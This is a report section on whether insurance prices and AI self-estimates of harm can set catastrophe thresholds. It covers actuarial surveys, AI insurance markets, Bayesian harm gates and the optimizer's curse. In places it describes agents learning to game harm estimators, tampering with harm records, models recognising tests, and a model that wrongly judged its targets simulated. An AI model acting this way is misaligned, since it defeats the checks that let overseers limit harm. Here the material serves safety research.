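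In the first survey, 463 actuaries returned questionnaires, 40% of those who received one. For one question, they priced a warranty for a computer part that costs $100 to repair, when the manufacturer had sold 100,000 computers. The table shows their median answers, converted to a price per computer.

| Best estimate of the chance of failure | Parts fail independently, chance known | Parts fail independently, chance ambiguous | All parts fail together, chance known | All parts fail together, chance ambiguous |
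|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.11 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| 1% | $1.05 | $2.00 | $1.22 | $11.11 |
| 10% | $10.00 | $12.50 | $12.50 | $25.00 |

When all the parts would fail together, ambiguity about the probability of failure raised the price about tenfold at a 0.1% chance, ninefold at 1% and twofold at 10%. These are medians of only 14 to 22 answers each, but *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1989) also found that aversion to ambiguity weakens as the probability rises. A defect in an AI model shared by thousands of businesses would combine the conditions that produced the largest surcharges, because it would be rare, its probability would be disputed, and it would affect all those businesses at once.

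The second survey drew 171 responses from underwriters, who decide whether to offer cover and at what price. They priced a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, an expected loss of $10,000. For a leak from an underground chemical tank, their average answers imply a premium of $17,500 when both the probability and the loss were known. The premium rose to $27,000 when only the probability was ambiguous, $24,400 when only the size of the loss was uncertain, and $32,300 when both were in doubt.

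Only 9% of the reinsurance underwriters in the third survey responded, so Kunreuther and colleagues also interviewed some. The underwriters they interviewed would usually charge more if experts disagreed about a probability, but tended to refuse cover at any price if they suspected that they lacked important information. An average of the prices on offer therefore leaves out the insurers who were most worried.

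Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, ran a similar experiment online with 80 US insurance professionals. Each priced cover against fire, flood and hurricane damage that would cost $100,000 per house. For one hazard, two modelling firms agreed on a 1% chance of damage. For another, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%. For the third, one firm estimated 0.5% and the other 2%. Average premiums for a year's cover were 25% higher with the shared range than with the agreed figure, and 30% higher when the firms disagreed.

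Much of this surcharge may come from averaging the two probabilities. The simple average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, which justifies a premium 25% higher than a 1% chance does. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this but gave the expected loss as $1,125 instead of $1,250. Median premiums in their study rose by 50% to 92.5%, so aversion to ambiguity probably explains part of the increase.

In all these studies, people answered questions about invented risks and had no money at stake. The results still suggest that a high premium can come from a high probability or from a low one that nobody trusts. Someone who sees only a premium of $32,300 for $1 million of cover cannot tell a 3% risk from a disputed 1% risk.

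### When pooling fails

Insurance works because losses on many policies tend to average out. If an insurer sells 10,000 similar, independent policies, the standard deviation of the average loss per policy is 1% of the standard deviation of the loss on a single policy. The insurer can then charge slightly more than the expected loss and rarely run short.

Correlation makes pooling policies less effective. If the correlation between any two policies is just 0.05, the standard deviation of the average loss stays above about 22% of the figure for one policy, however many policies the insurer sells.

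When the mean loss is infinite, pooling fails even if the losses are independent, as it does for a bank with two business lines. The capital needed is multiplied by 2^(1/a) for two lines and by n^(1/a) for n policies. If the exponent a is 0.7, 100 policies need about 720 times as much capital as one, or about seven times as much per policy. Each new customer makes the others more expensive to cover, and no finite premium can cover the infinite expected loss.

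Insurers solve this problem by limiting what they pay. If each policy pays at most $25 million, the mean payment is finite, and payments on independent policies average out again. But a shared cause could still trigger 1,000 policies at once and cost $25 billion. Insurers therefore also use exclusions, which remove some causes of loss from the cover, and aggregate caps, which limit the total they pay across many claims.

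### The losses that a premium leaves out

Because of these limits, a premium covers only the insurer's share of the harm. In the next table, losses follow a power law that starts at $1 million, the policy pays up to $25 million, and no loss can exceed $1 trillion.

| Tail exponent | Average insurance payment per loss | Average total harm per loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $2.6 million | $3.0 million |
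| 1.1 | $3.8 million | $8.5 million |
| 0.7 | $6.4 million | $208 million |

The average payment rises by a factor of 2.5 from the first row to the last, while the average harm rises by a factor of about 70. An insurer can price this policy reasonably well without knowing the exponent, but a regulator who wants to limit expected harm needs to know it.

Nuclear power shows the same gap between premiums and harm. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the liability of US reactor operators. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes to a second layer, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing above that, and Congress would have to decide how to compensate the remaining victims. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost around $190 billion. If an accident that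 expensive happened in the United States, the two layers would cover about 8% of the damage.

Suppose an insurer thinks a site has a 1-in-5,000 chance each year of an accident that exhausts the first layer. The insurer's expected payment is $100,000 a year, whether such accidents cost an average of $20 billion or $200 billion. But the expected harm is $4 million a year at the lower average and $40 million at the higher.

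According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, insurers priced nuclear risk with remarkable accuracy from at least the 1970s, despite very limited data. This is good evidence that insurers can estimate how often an unfamiliar technology will produce claims, but the nuclear insurers had to estimate losses only up to a limit.

Insurance Thought Leadership's *Reducing Losses From Extreme Events* explains that before 11 September 2001, US insurers covered terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge, even though a truck bomb had damaged the World Trade Center in 1993. Within months of the 2001 attacks, most refused to cover it, although the underlying risk had surely changed much less than their willingness to insure it.

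Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and has the government share large losses. Under the current terms, an insurer first pays losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant types of business. The government then pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in such premiums and $5.2 billion in terrorism losses would pay $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the total. The law stops all payments once the year's losses reach $100 billion. The government charges nothing in advance for its share, so the premium leaves out most of the cost of a very large attack.

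### AI insurance in late 2026

Most AI cover in 2026 resembles terrorism cover before the September 11 attacks, in that insurers cover the risk without naming it in the policy or charging for it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that such policies accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March.

Insurers have begun to remove cover for AI losses. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed for AI exclusions. State regulators had approved over 80% of these requests by April. Most filings use standard wording that became available in January. The insurer W.R. Berkley went further and proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. In July, the organisation that drafts the standard wording confirmed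 that it was working on exclusions for AI agents.

An AI exclusion is weak evidence that an insurer considers AI dangerous. AIG obtained permission to use one but says it has no current plans to do so. Insurers mostly lack the information to set a price. CSIS points out that customers know which models they use and how well they supervise them, but insurers often don't. Past losses don't show what a typical claim would be either, because they range from a refund of 812 Canadian dollars, which an airline owed after its chatbot invented a policy, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

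A few companies do sell explicit AI cover.

| Seller | What it covers | Reported maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system that performs below an agreed standard | Not reported |
| Armilla AI | Errors, underperformance and breaches of regulation | $25 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | AI agents, after certification and quarterly tests | $50 million |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | Not reported |

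OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Even this is less than a third of the $1 billion in damage that California's SB 53 uses to define a catastrophe. An analyst would again need the tail exponent to estimate the chance of a $1 billion loss from the price of a $50 million policy.

Accumulation is the main reason limits stay low. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. A thousand policies that each pay $50 million would cost $50 billion, which is roughly where *Underwriting the Agent Economy* expects private cover to run out. It therefore recommends that insurers exclude, for now, losses that begin with a failure at the underlying model's supplier. This would make ordinary AI policies easier to sell, but their premiums would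 not reflect the shared failures that could cause the largest losses.

### Proposals for covering an AI catastrophe

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests dividing the cost of a catastrophe into layers, as Price-Anderson does. According to CSIS, private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, and an industry-financed fund would pay the next tens of billions. The government would cover losses above that. Catastrophe bonds could raise more money from investors.

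The industry layer could be a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. US nuclear operators have one, and they also inspect each other's plants, because an accident at one would cost them all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues for a law that requires the few leading AI developers to buy catastrophe cover and encourages them to form a mutual. The law would bar each developer from relying solely on an insurer it owns by itself. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposed nuclear-style rules that would make developers liable for catastrophes without proof of fault, up to a limit.

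An AI mutual would have far fewer members than the nuclear scheme, which spreads a loss over more than 90 reactors. If five developers shared a $20 billion loss equally, each would owe $4 billion, possibly just as the accident was destroying demand for their products. CSIS also points out that reactors are in known places, while a faulty model may cause losses in thousands of businesses, and someone has to decide whether those losses count as one event. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over about $1.4 billion of claims until 2024, because the insurers said an exclusion for acts of war applied.

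CSIS wants Congress to prepare a public backstop but to collect incident data before setting its size. A badly designed backstop could increase the risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that the terrorism scheme works in practice as a subsidy, and cites evidence that it has made the companies it protects less careful.

The insurance law experts Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the market needs less help. CSIS quotes them as expecting worries about insuring AI to prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and expect a specialised market to develop as it did for cyber risk. They may well be right about ordinary business losses, but growth in $50 million policies would not show that anyone can cover a $50 billion catastrophe.

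Many of the people making these proposals have a commercial interest in them. AIUC, which led the work on *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, sells AI policies and employs Trout. Other contributors work for insurers, brokers and AI developers. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the CSIS study, designed the independent verification system that the study recommends. Their arguments may still be right, but these ties are a reason to look for outside evidence when they predict that insurers will be able to price AI risk.

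### Could prices inform thresholds?

The case for using prices is that an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, while an evaluator may lose some reputation. Insurers can also inspect a system before they cover it and charge less for better safeguards.

Comparing prices may be more useful than estimating a probability from a single price. Suppose an insurer quotes $4 million for one system and $5 million for another, with the same limits, exclusions and capital charge. Whatever the loading is, the $1 million difference reflects how much more the insurer expects to pay out on the second system. A developer could use such quotes to judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost.

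However, the price may add little to what evaluators already know. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that insurers base their prices largely on performance tests, because claims records go out of date too quickly. If the tests miss a failure because the model recognises that it is being tested, the premium won't reflect that failure either. According to the same report, insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse, which could lead to several of the catastrophes that regulators most want to prevent.

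Prices are a less reliable guide to risk when there are only a few sellers, because one company's wish to grow can set the price. Competition among more sellers creates a different bias, since the cheapest quote tends to come from the insurer that underestimates the risk most. If five insurers make independent estimates that are each typically wrong by a factor of two, the lowest will usually be less than half the true value. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to make their customers more secure.

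An AI catastrophe bond could avoid the problem of capped liability by paying according to total damage. Most catastrophe bonds pay according to the insurer's own losses, but 15% of the amount issued in the second quarter of 2026 depended on losses across the whole industry. Suppose investors accepted a spread of 5% on a bond that would lose them their whole deposit if one AI incident caused more than $1 billion in damage. At the average multiple for all catastrophe bonds, 2.44, the implied chance of such an incident is about 2% a year. At the average for recent cyber bonds, 6.49, it is about 0.8%. That range would be narrow enough to be useful for a limit near 1 in 100, but not for one near 1 in a million, where the price would be almost entirely loading. Prices would be meaningless for the most extreme harms, such as human extinction, because no investor or insurer would survive to collect.

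The payout cap on ordinary liability cover can make the system with the higher expected harm cheaper to insure. Suppose one system has a 1% chance each year of causing a $500 million loss, and another has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. A policy that pays up to $500 million has an expected annual cost of $5 million for the first system and $500,000 for the second. The insurer would rightly charge less for the second system, although its expected harm is $1 billion a year, 200 times that of the first.

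## Whether AI systems can estimate the harm of their own actions

An AI agent that screens its own actions has to estimate the harm from each one, whereas insurers estimate the losses from a whole system over a year. The limits for a single action are therefore far smaller. If a service takes a billion actions a day and society accepts one catastrophe in 10,000 years, the service will take 3.65 × 10^15 actions in that time, and the acceptable probability of catastrophe is about 3 × 10^-16 per action. By the rule of three, confirming such a rate from the service's own record would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

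The budget doesn't have to be split equally among actions. Most actions, such as reading a file, could hardly contribute to a catastrophe. If a simple rule picked out the 1,000 actions a day that could, each of those could be allowed a chance of catastrophe of about 3 × 10^-10. But the rule would have to miss almost none of them. A single missed action a day with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would use almost four times the budget for the whole service.

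A budget per action also assumes that one action causes the harm. An agent could assemble a cyberattack from hundreds of steps that each look harmless, so it would have to estimate the harm of the whole plan.

### How well AI systems forecast

AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people. On 20 August 2026, a bot led the summer table of a cup open to both on the forecasting platform Metaculus, with 661 points to 621 for the best human, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reports these standings in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). In a separate Metaculus contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that chance could easily explain a gap that small. The gap had been 20 points in the second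 quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July. (Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.)

Judging an action requires a conditional forecast of how the chance of harm changes if the agent acts. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in tests the institute ran about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

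A gate can make the wrong decision even when the conditional forecast it uses is accurate. Suppose operators mostly use an emergency restart on servers that are already failing. Outages often follow restarts, so a forecaster who learns from the records will predict a high chance of an outage after a restart, even if restarting usually prevents one. The gate needs an estimate of the restart's effect on the chance of an outage. The institute is studying the difference between conditional forecasts and causal effects with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

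Direct evidence on forecasts below 1% is scarce. In 2022, the institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, and 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. One that did happen was AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. A single miss proves little, since events given a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43. Forecasters' accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run catastrophe, so a good record on short-run questions does not show whose tiny probabilities to trust.

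Estimates of small probabilities can also depend on how the question is asked. In a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute said the team had been surprised by how much the public's answers depended on whether the survey asked for odds or percentages.

Prediction markets provide far more data, but mostly on less extreme probabilities. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million trades on Polymarket, where a contract pays a dollar if an event happens. Buyers of contracts priced under 10 cents lost 19 cents per dollar spent. For a contract priced at 5 cents, that would mean a true chance of about 4%. But the confidence interval for this loss includes zero, and when each group of related contracts is given equal weight, buyers gained 4 cents per dollar. Many trades depend on the same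 outcome, so even 588 million of them do not settle whether prices below 10 cents are too high or too low.

### Why scores reveal little about rare events

Forecasting contests usually score probability forecasts with either the Brier score or the logarithmic score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower is better for both.

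| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 10^-6 | 0.000000000001 | 0.999998 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |

Forecasts that give an event a probability of 10^-3 and 10^-6 earn almost the same score when the event doesn't happen, although one is 1,000 times the other. It takes about 3,000 forecasting questions without an event to favour 10^-6 over 10^-3 by 20 to 1, and about three million to favour 10^-9 over 10^-6 by the same ratio.

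*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that under the Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, no skill with very rare events can make up for confusing 40% chances with 60% chances. A forecaster who says 40% on one question when the true probability is 60% loses as much on average as one who says 10^-6 instead of 10^-3 on 40,000 questions. Under the logarithmic score, the rare-event error matches that loss after about 14 questions. The logarithmic score is therefore a much better choice for rare harms, but nearly all of the penalty for underestimating them comes from the one question in 1,000 where the event happens.

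Checking calibration, which means comparing stated probabilities with actual frequencies, doesn't show whether an agent can tell harmful actions from safe ones. If one action in a million causes harm, an agent that assigns every action a 10^-6 probability of harm is perfectly calibrated, but a gate that relied on its estimates would allow every action or none.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains why judging forecasters only on the cases where disaster struck rewards the wrong ones, because the best strategy is then to predict disaster every time.

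A more fundamental limit is that no expected score can reliably separate forecasts by how heavy their tails are, even when forecasters report their whole distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove this for properties such as the shape parameter in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*. For example, if a thin-tailed forecast is changed so that one outcome in 100 million comes from a distribution with an infinite mean, the expected score barely changes, but the expected harm becomes infinite.

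*Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) replies that the same trick works for ordinary quantities such as the variance, and that any score can test a forecast only over the range the data cover. With a million observations, there is a 99% chance that none comes from the altered part of the distribution. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) gives a way to check reliability for extreme outcomes, but it still requires observations of such outcomes.

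Scoring probability estimates works better when the true probability is known. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* introduces a family of scoring rules for estimates of how likely rare outputs are, with probabilities such as 10^-5 to 10^-9. An evaluator can sometimes establish how often a model produces an output by sampling the model a huge number of times, but nobody can measure the probability of a real-world catastrophe this way.

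One advantage agents have over people in tournaments is that they can make far more forecasts. A service that takes a billion actions a day could test a claimed probability of 10^-3 within seconds, provided that someone notices each harm and traces it to the action. A year without any harm would put an upper bound of about 8 × 10^-12 per action on the average rate, which is still 30,000 times the budget.

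### A bound from the most worrying plausible theory

A gate can check whether any plausible theory predicts that an action is dangerous, rather than rely on a single estimate. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* considers several theories that fit the data equally well, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. If only the correct theory predicts harm, a majority vote among the theories gives the wrong answer. Acting on the most pessimistic theory's estimate is always safe in this case, but it may be far too cautious.

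Mathematically, each theory assigns probabilities to everything the system might observe. The system gives each theory a starting weight. After every observation, it multiplies each theory's weight by the probability that theory assigned to the observation, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. The rescaled weights are the posterior, which measures how plausible each theory is after the data.

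If the observations are independent and come from one fixed source, the true theory eventually has the largest weight. The gate then picks the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm probability. If that theory is not the true one, it has less weight, so its harm probability must be higher. The chosen theory's harm probability is therefore at least as high as the true theory's. The proof does not give the number of observations needed.

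An agent's observations are not independent, because they depend on its earlier actions. For this case, the paper proves that the chance of the true theory's weight ever falling below a fraction d of its starting value is at most d. This gives the bound described earlier, which can multiply the harm estimate by 2,000. A stronger bound avoids the multiplication. The gate ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. Then

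P(harm under the true theory) ≤ the largest P(harm) under any kept theory

If α is smaller than d times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − d, this holds for every action the agent ever considers.

Suppose theory A has 90% of the weight and predicts a harm probability of 10^-9, B has 9.9% and predicts 10^-8, and C has 0.1% and predicts 1%. The weighted average is about 10^-5. If d is 5% and the true theory started with a weight of 1%, α must be below 0.05%. C's weight is above that, so the gate keeps C, and its prediction of 1% becomes the bound. If the limit on harm probability is 10^-4, the action is allowed using the average but blocked using the bound.

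At a budget of 3 × 10^-16, theory C would block the action even if it predicted only a 10^-12 chance of harm per action. Cutting C's weight by a factor of 20 through harm-free operation alone would then take about three trillion actions, or eight years at a billion a day. Other evidence, such as an inspection of the software the action runs, could discredit the theory sooner.

### What happened in a simulated test

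The same paper tests these gates in a game where an agent chooses among ten options for up to 25 turns. Each option has a set of yes/no features, and a hidden list of ten yes/no values determines how much the features add to the average reward. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory. A reward above a set level causes an explosion that ends the game, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety.

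A gate given the true harm probabilities prevented almost all explosions when its limit was low enough. A limit of 10% per action was too high, because 25 actions that each carried a 10% risk would cause an explosion in 93% of games.

The behavior of the gate based on the stronger bound depended heavily on α. With α near 1, the gate rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. It blocked almost everything when α was near 0, so the agent was safe but earned little. In between, it performed much like a gate that averaged the theories' predictions. Since the 1,024 theories started with equal weights, a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 1 in 20,000, at the very cautious end of the range.

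The gate's average reliability was also misleading. At high values of α, the gate overestimated the probability of harm for many fairly safe actions but usually underestimated it for actions whose true probability of harm was 50%.

### Over-rejection and missing theories

The paper leaves open how to limit unnecessary blocking. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. One suggested remedy is a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour, but an agent allowed only to copy demonstrated actions is much less useful.

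All of these guarantees require the true theory to be among the candidates. The paper shows what can go wrong otherwise with a fair coin and two theories, one saying that heads are more likely and the other that tails are. Suppose they put the chance of heads at 60% and 40%. After 10,000 flips, getting 100 more heads than tails would be unremarkable, but it would favour the first theory by about 4 × 10^17 to 1. Later flips can reverse this, and the weights swing forever between near-certainty in one false theory and near-certainty in the other.

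When the data are independent, the weight at least concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. But closeness depends mostly on how well a theory predicts ordinary observations, and a theory can do that almost perfectly while being wrong about the tail, as the hybrid curve in the opening example could be.

Records of harm can also be wrong. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when someone records it. No data can distinguish them until the recording fails, and then the data favour the wrong theory, the one that predicts the records. The paper proposes counting tampering with the records as harm, so that the gate can block the first attempt.

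LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio co-leads, has since worked on a different danger, that the estimator itself might understate harm to get an outcome it prefers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a predictor whose training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. The training data present most text as a claim that somebody made, not as a fact. Under stated assumptions, they prove that

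P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous before training begins, at any level of training error, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. They argue that R is tiny because a catastrophe would require many coordinated underestimates, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the team has proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

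The proof does not address honest mistakes, or whether the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard. Such mistakes and insufficient data are the main obstacles to estimating a probability as small as 3 × 10^-16, so an honest predictor would remove a reason to distrust the estimate but would not make it precise.

The proposed gate also measures risk in relative terms. It withholds an answer if answering would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with not answering. A rise from 10^-16 to 10^-14 therefore counts nearly the same as a rise from 10^-4 to 10^-2, even though the second adds a trillion times as much risk. Koessler and colleagues' argument for limiting absolute increases also applies here.

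### Searching for underestimated harm

An estimator that is right on average can still fail when an agent searches for actions whose estimated harm falls below the limit. Suppose every plan for some task has a true harm probability of 10^-4, and the limit is 10^-6. The estimator's errors have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude and are independent across plans.

| Plans the agent tries | Typical lowest estimate | Chance that at least one plan passes |
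|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-4 | 2% |
| 10 | 3 × 10^-6 | 21% |
| 100 | 3 × 10^-7 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 6 × 10^-8 | Over 99.9% |

The true harm probability is 10^-4 in every row. Picking the option with the best estimate tends to mean picking one whose estimate is too optimistic, an effect decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. This can happen without any bad intentions on the agent's part if the gate lets it try again.

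Random audits of plans that pass the gate can understate the risk of the plan an agent chooses. Suppose 99% of plans have a harm probability of 10^-8 and the other 1% have one of 10^-3, with the same limit and estimator. The gate blocks nearly all the dangerous plans, so a randomly chosen plan that passes has an average harm probability of 2 × 10^-8. But suppose the dangerous plans also do the task better, and the agent starts with 100,000 plans and picks the best performer that passes. About 1,000 of the plans are dangerous, and there is a 74% chance that at least one passes. The agent's chosen plan therefore has an average harm probability of about 7 × 10^-4, roughly 30,000 times the audit figure.

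Training can make this worse. If developers reward an agent for completing tasks and the gate blocks some of its plans, the agent may learn which kinds of plan the estimator misjudges. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* lists this as an open problem. When an agent estimates its own harm, the mistake behind a bad plan can also distort the estimate. If an agent wrongly concludes that its targets are simulated, as Claude Mythos 5 often did, it will estimate the harm as close to zero.

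One correction is to pull each estimate towards the usual value for similar plans. If such plans normally have a harm probability near 10^-4, an estimate of 6 × 10^-8 is more likely to be an error than a sign of an unusually safe plan. The usual value is hard to know for new kinds of action. Another correction is to have a separate estimator check only the agent's final choice. If its errors are independent of the first estimator's, it would pass a plan from the table only 2% of the time. The developer must also limit resubmissions, or the agent will end up searching for plans that both estimators wrongly pass.

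### Choosing a decision rule

A gate needs a rule for turning an uncertain estimate into a decision.

| Rule | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | Errors are small and the agent has not searched for them | Little delay, but underestimated harms get through |
| Upper confidence bound | The stated range of error is correct | Blocks many safe actions |
| Average loss in the worst cases | The mean is finite and the tail is known | A long loss record or a strong assumption |
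| Conformal tail control | Future actions resemble past ones | A very large record of known outcomes |
| Exposure limits | The harm passes through something the limit covers | Delay and less useful agents |

Suppose an agent's median estimate of the probability that an action causes harm is 10^-7, the limit is 10^-6, and the estimate has the same tenfold error as before. The median is below the limit, but the average is 14 times the median, or 1.4 × 10^-6, which is above it. The average is higher because high values of the true probability raise it far more than low values reduce it. The average is the better point estimate to compare with a limit on probability, since it gives the chance of harm after allowing for the error.

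A 95% upper confidence bound is even stricter, at 44 times the median. For the agent that tries 1,000 plans, each with a true harm probability of 10^-4, it cuts the chance that at least one passes from almost 100% to about 12%. If the agent tries 10,000 plans, the chance rises to 74%. A bound that covers all 1,000 plans at once would have to be about 7,800 times the median, and would block every plan with an estimate above roughly 10^-10.

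Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, takes severity into account. In the opening example, the power law and the hybrid have the same 1-in-100 loss of $21.5 million, but the worst 1% of losses average $64.5 million under the power law and about $36 million under the hybrid. A $50 million cap on that average would block an action under the power law and allow it under the hybrid, but the evaluator would have to know which curve was right. The cap would also block every action whose losses have a tail exponent of 1 or less, because the average is then infinite.

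A limit on the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes is better suited to a year's total losses than to single actions. If an action has less than a 1% chance of causing any loss, its worst 1% of outcomes include every possible loss. Their average is then exactly 100 times the expected loss, so limiting it is the same as limiting expected loss.

Conformal methods avoid assuming any shape for the tail. The developer takes n past cases with known outcomes and counts the number k in which the gate would have allowed a loss above a stated size. The developer then tightens the gate until

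(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ limit

The average chance of allowing such a loss is within the limit if tightening the gate never lets through additional losses and the next case comes from the same source as the past ones. With 10,000 cases, the lowest limit this method can guarantee is about 1 in 10,000, even if k is zero. A limit of 3 × 10^-16 would need 10,000 years of records from the billion-action service. The guarantee fails if the agent learns to get past the gate, because its new actions no longer resemble the old cases.

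A developer can limit an AI system's exposure to reduce the possible loss instead of estimating its probability. Suppose the developer wants an expected harm of at most one cent per action. If an action could cost $1 trillion, the probability of that loss must be no more than 10^-14. A system taking a billion actions a day would have to run for about 800 years without harm to confirm this. If a spending cap keeps the loss below $10,000, a probability of 10^-6 is low enough, and three million harm-free actions would confirm it. The system would take that many actions in about four minutes, though noticing any harm may take much longer.

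Losses can add up across agents even if each agent is capped. If a million agents can each spend $1,000 and one defect affects them all, they could lose $1 billion in a day. The developer therefore also needs to cap the total, as insurers do, and must enforce both caps outside the agents' control.

Reversibility limits harm by giving people time to undo an action. For example, a bank could hold an agent's payments for 24 hours, although this would also delay every legitimate payment by a day. If staff catch 99% of the harmful payments, the expected loss falls by a factor of 100, unless the ones they miss tend to be the largest.

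A staged rollout limits how many people a new fault can affect. Giving a new agent 1% of the traffic for ten days produces 100 million actions. If none causes harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 3 × 10^-8 per action, which could still mean 30 harmful actions a day at full scale. Staged rollouts are good at catching common faults early, but they cannot show that a catastrophe is rare enough, and attackers may wait until the agent is widely used.

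None of these limits works well when the harm comes from information. A model that explains how to make a dangerous pathogen spends no money, and nobody can take the answer back. The developer can restrict who may ask or refuse the whole category of request, which avoids having to estimate the harm of each answer but also turns away legitimate researchers.
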